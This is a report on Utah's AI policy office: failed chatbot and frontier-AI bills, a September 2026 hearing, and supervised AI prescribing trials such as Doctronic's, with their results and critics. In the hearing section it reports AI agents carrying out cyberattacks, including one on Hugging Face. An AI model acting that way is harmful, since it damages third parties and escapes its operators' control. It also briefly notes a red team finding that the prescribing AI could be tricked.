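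As introduced, the bill revived some ideas that House Bill 452 had made optional. It would have required companies to look for signs of crisis or dependency across a whole conversation, not just in single messages. From May 2027 they would have had to commission an independent assessment of their safety measures or give outside researchers reasonable access. They would also have had to publish how long typical and heavy users spent with the chatbot, separately for minors and adults. The office could have audited these disclosures.

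By late February, Cabrera reported, the bill also required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a human. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, objected that Fiefia's AI bills rested on "speculative fears" and the experience of a few unrepresentative users, and that they might violate the First Amendment. Cullimore had expected the Senate to support the chatbot bill as a consumer protection measure. The bill passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

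Cullimore had proposed a replacement text on 5 March. An AI-generated summary on the bill tracker of the Better Utah Institute, a state advocacy group, describes a version that would have instructed the office to study broader chatbot safety standards and report to lawmakers in late 2026. The bill failed, so that instruction never took effect.

### The 2026 agenda

The office's work on all three current topics starts with existing law. In health care, it is asking where AI can safely be used to support care. Clinics and hospitals in Utah use AI to draft notes, schedule visits, flag scans and route patients, but providers can't always tell which existing rules on medicine, licensing, privacy and records cover these uses. The office planned to report its findings to the Business and Labor Interim Committee in 2026.

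The liability study considers whether the developer, the company that deployed the AI, a professional who relied on its output, or the user should be liable for harm that the AI helps cause. The Legislature left this question open when it dropped the duty of care from House Bill 452. The office is reviewing Utah's law on defective products, professional duty and negligence, and wants a rule that places responsibility "where the real decision was made". That rule will be hard to apply when a doctor approves an AI recommendation after a few seconds' thought, and the office is examining how liability changes with how much of the decision a human made.

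The third topic is AI agents, which can book, buy, file documents, negotiate and move money for a user. If an agent orders the wrong product, the legal questions are whether the user authorized the purchase and whether the seller could rely on it. Courts have long answered such questions about human agents, and the office is testing how far those answers apply to AI agents and what records a business or consumer would need to see.

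### The September 2026 hearing

On 15 September 2026, Boyd advised the committee against a state extinction plan, arguing that AI did not yet have the necessary capabilities, KSL reported. He accepted that systems far more capable than humans could be dangerous, but said nobody knew what to do that far ahead.

Boyd's advice on nearer risks was more concrete. AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks, including one by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and details had emerged only afterward. Boyd said that the models involved were not available to the public and that no one knew whether companies had disclosed every problem. He therefore said it was important to report dangerous incidents, in addition to his suggestions on capability reports and whistleblowers. A state can't watch systems that companies keep private unless someone reports on them, which is a weakness in the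 office's position that it is "just watching" the issue.

Representative Ken Ivory pressed Boyd on what the state should be doing about the risk. Senator Dan McCay objected, arguing that companies already face legal consequences if their technology causes harm. He feared that too much oversight would help Chinese competitors.

The Legislature had already considered much of what Boyd suggested. Fiefia's House Bill 286 on frontier AI would have protected whistleblowers and made developers publish risk assessments and report safety incidents to the office. KSL's *The trust factor* described the bill as independent of the state's research-led work on deepfakes and companions. The bill never left the House, according to PBS Utah's *What's next for bills that didn't pass the Legislature* (2026). Cullimore objected at the time that it might influence how companies build future models, when Utah's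 approach had been to regulate the effects of existing ones.

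## How supervised company trials feed the research

The surveys and consultations behind the office's studies mostly record what people think about AI. A company trial can add data on what happens when Utahns use a product. If the product does little harm while the state relaxes a rule for it, that is some evidence that the rule is stricter than necessary for that use.

### Two kinds of agreement

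A regulatory mitigation agreement temporarily relaxes a rule for a company. It can give the company time to fix a violation before the state penalizes it, lower its fines, or set other terms suited to the product. Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but an agreement with Doctronic, which makes an AI health assistant, lets the company's software renew some prescriptions.

A joint interpretation agreement only clarifies the law. For example, a clinic might ask whether a rule on patient records covers a note that AI drafted and a doctor deleted, and agree on the answer with the office and the responsible regulator. No signed agreement of this kind had become public by early December 2026, so this example is hypothetical.

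The 2026 amendments allowed courts, public schools and universities, and local governments to sign either kind as the responsible body.

### Entry tests and limits

The Utah Legislature set five tests for both kinds. A company must show that:

- it has the expertise to develop, implement and use the AI responsibly, or to supervise its use;
- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the trial;
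- the product could bring consumers substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement;
- it has an effective plan to monitor and minimize the risks;
- the scale, scope and duration of the trial suit those risks.

The third test requires only potential benefits, which is reasonable because the trial is meant to find out whether they exist. The test is a poor fit for joint interpretation agreements because these agreements don't relax enforcement.

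Every agreement must specify the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, any relief from the rules, what the company must tell consumers, and what it must report for the office's audits. The limits may cover the number and types of users and where they live. In 2026, lawmakers added the disclosure and reporting requirements and required the office to audit each product regularly. All laws that an agreement does not expressly change still apply.

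The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. A trial can initially last up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of 12 months each, so a trial can run for up to three years. Before 2026, the office could grant only one extension.

### Eight steps to a signed agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out the steps for health care products:

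1. The office and the company have an informal conversation about the product and the rules that affect it.
2. The company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages on why it needs relief and how Utahns might benefit.
3. The two sides discuss the proposal, and the office brings in the relevant agencies.
4. The company submits an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, on the product's medical uses, technology, rollout and risks. The office reviews it first and then sends it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience.
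5. The two sides discuss the reviewers' findings, and the company may have to revise its plan.
6. The company provides a demonstration or a test version, along with its privacy, insurance and customer agreements. The office tries the product in realistic situations and also red-teams it, which means deliberately trying to make it fail.
7. They negotiate the final terms.
8. They sign the agreement, as does the head of the responsible agency, and the company can launch the product.

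The outside clinical reviewers are unpaid volunteers whom the office matches to proposals by specialty. They have about a week to respond, and the office keeps their names confidential, TechBuzz News reported. Confidentiality may help reviewers speak freely, but it prevents the public from checking them for conflicts of interest.

### What companies report

Each month, a company sends data on performance, safety and adverse events to the office, and they meet to discuss the data. Quarterly reports add trends and lessons. By the end of the eleventh month, the company submits an annual report on safety and on public health benefits, such as better access to care or fewer emergency room visits. The company can also use this report to ask for an extension or a change in the law.

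The office expects a public report each quarter as well. At a minimum, this should give:

- the current phase of the trial;
- the dates on which the trial moved between phases, and the results that justified each move;
- how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagreed with each other;
- a general description of the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the AI.

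The comparison between human reviewers is the most useful of these measures, because doctors often differ over the same case. If a doctor disagrees with an AI system in 9% of cases and two doctors disagree just as often, the system may be about as reliable as a second doctor. If two doctors disagree in only 1% of cases, the same 9% would suggest that the system is less reliable than a second doctor.

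### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

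The agreement relaxed three sets of rules, though patients can still sue. The licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription. It also eased some telehealth rules, so the AI system does not have to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Finally, it agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber on a renewal.

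Under the last of these terms, the division gave up its power to discipline Doctronic's named physician for relying on the AI system. This weakens one of the assurances from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which says that a named physician is accountable for every refill and that clinical agreements leave licensing standards "untouched".

To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It then approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

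The original list had about 190 medicines, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. Fortune (2026) reported that the list left out injectables and drugs for ADHD and pain management, although it included common painkillers such as ibuprofen. The office later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache medicines. Butalbital can be habit-forming, so the first review should have excluded it, since the program had promised to leave out addictive drugs.

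The plan was to reduce human review in three phases. Doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy, then check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterward. After that, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The office has since tightened the first phase by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 filled prescriptions of its own before advancing, so easy allergy renewals don't count toward the total for heart drugs.

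### The first results

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its system and its clinicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate." An outside red team found that the system might be vulnerable to users who deliberately tried to trick it. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

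In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarized:

- The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases.
- The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information for the rest.
- For 97% of them, either the first or a second doctor found renewal appropriate.
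- The AI system referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI system's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. To measure disagreement between doctors fairly, two doctors would independently review the same random sample, including cases that the first approved.

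The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about an important symptom, the reviewer might not notice. The office has started an independent review. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, it also examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which could reveal such gaps. Its later list of changes to the agreement does not include that requirement.

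The trial has already produced better evidence about renewals than the company brought to it. Doctronic's proposal cited a study, written partly by its founders, in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from handling renewals, so the study was not good evidence about renewals. For actual renewals in Utah, the first reviewer agreed with the AI system's recommendations 91% of the time.

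### The medical board's objections

In a letter on 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The signers argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without this review may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had told them about the program only after it was live.

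The office and the licensing division refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they said a doctor was still approving every refill, several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had no financial interest in the outcome. They noted that the board's role was advisory and invited it to review the trial's data and future proposals. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was "participating in the process as designed", with safeguards and continued physician involvement (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*).

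The state's reply is convincing about the first phase, in which a doctor approved each refill. It is weaker on the later phases, when the AI system can send a refill to a pharmacy before a doctor has seen it. The state also did not dispute that it had left the board out. In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share results with the board and described the trial as a chance for the board to learn.

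Other critics focused on those later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspension and warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly may rubber-stamp AI decisions, in which case high agreement rates could partly reflect deference. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford raised the problem of "scope creep", in which a vendor may significantly change a system already in use with less scrutiny than it first received.

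Some experts think Doctronic's product also falls under the authority of the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. The company's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### ElizaChat, Dentacor and Legion Health

ElizaChat signed the first agreement in December 2024. The company had to set up a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults, TechBuzz News (2024) reported. The state could therefore use the trial to learn how a mental health chatbot should refer a user in danger. Dentacor followed in May 2025, according to GovTech. Its trial tests whether AI can help diagnose dental problems from X-rays, Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

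Legion Health's trial is narrower than Doctronic's. It tests renewals of maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, because up to 500,000 Utahns lack adequate access to mental health care, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The AI system may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

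Legion's agreement also requires the AI system to match doctors' judgment in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement named this match rate as a benchmark but set no minimum. Doctronic's published rate of 91% would fall below Legion's standard if both companies count disagreements the same way.

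### The October 2026 expansion

On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more trials. August AI will handle prescription refills, Expect Fitness will provide pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels for it. Nolla's trial is the first in Utah to let AI issue an initial prescription, and prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026).

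The three prescribing trials with published review stages compare as follows:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew common medicines | Renew psychiatric medicines | Start treatment for mild acne |
| Review before prescribing | One doctor; 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | One doctor; first 250 requests | Two independent doctors; hundreds of cases |
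| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, and no missed safety stops |
| Review after prescribing | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly reviews |
| Long-term review | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Nolla may not treat minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or anyone with severe acne. It must report a serious adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors must again approve every prescription. Its two-doctor review could provide the human comparison that Doctronic's results lack.

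The expansion addresses some of the objections. The medical board now has an AI working group that meets with the office and comments on proposals. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators will review AI decisions with patients' identities removed and test the safeguards. They will also vet new proposals, though the office applies that step only "moving forward".

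Human review remains the main dispute. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three new trials could eventually provide care or medicines without it. Better evaluators can help the state decide whether this is safe, but the American College of Physicians objects to any system that renews medicines without a doctor's review at the time.

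### What the trials can show

The trials are good at finding frequent problems, such as software that misreads labels or refers too many easy cases to doctors. They are much less able to show whether patients end up healthier. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track access, safety, cost and whether patients took their medicine. But the agreement requires no comparison group. People who choose an online service may already be more organized about their medicines than those who let prescriptions lapse, so good results might reflect who signed up. The office could compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew through a clinic.

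Rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose the AI system causes a serious injury in one of every 10,000 renewals. A trial of 1,250 renewals would have about a 12% chance of including even one such injury, and the state would need about 30,000 renewals for a 95% chance. An error this rare would still hurt many people if the service spread nationwide, which is why a critic told Fortune that small error rates matter at scale. The absence of serious incidents in Doctronic's first months therefore rules out frequent serious harm but not rare harm.

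Companies also supply most of the data. The office says it verifies key figures, and it can end an agreement, which gives companies a reason to cooperate. However, a company that wants an extension benefits from favorable results, and it can change its product during the trial. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after reviewers found it too cautious. Agreement rates measured before such a change would apply to an older version of the product.

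### From trials to law

No trial has yet led the office to recommend that the relief it granted become permanent. ElizaChat's agreement may have helped shape House Bill 452, but the office published its main proposals for that law in October 2024, two months before the agreement, so those proposals cannot have been based on the trial's results.

The closest link is a draft law on clinical AI that the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published on 24 November 2026. For ordinary use, it would require "meaningful review", in which a licensed professional evaluates each output before it reaches the patient and can change or reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), it would not be enough to check a sample, to check afterward, or to rely on a clinician with too many cases or too little time.

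Under these rules, the later phases of Doctronic's trial would lack meaningful review. AI systems that act before a clinician reviews their decisions could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, and whoever controls them could face malpractice claims, as a health care provider can. The draft adopts much of what the critics wanted for ordinary medical practice and confines the more autonomous systems to supervised trials. Current law limits those trials to three years, so companies would need another change in the law to continue after that.

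The draft addresses questions that the trials raised, such as what counts as human oversight and who is liable when there is no human oversight. Nonalgorithmic's account cites no trial data to support the draft's terms, and the office is still inviting comments on the text. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, but the same account described the trial as still running on 1 December, which suggests that the office extended it.
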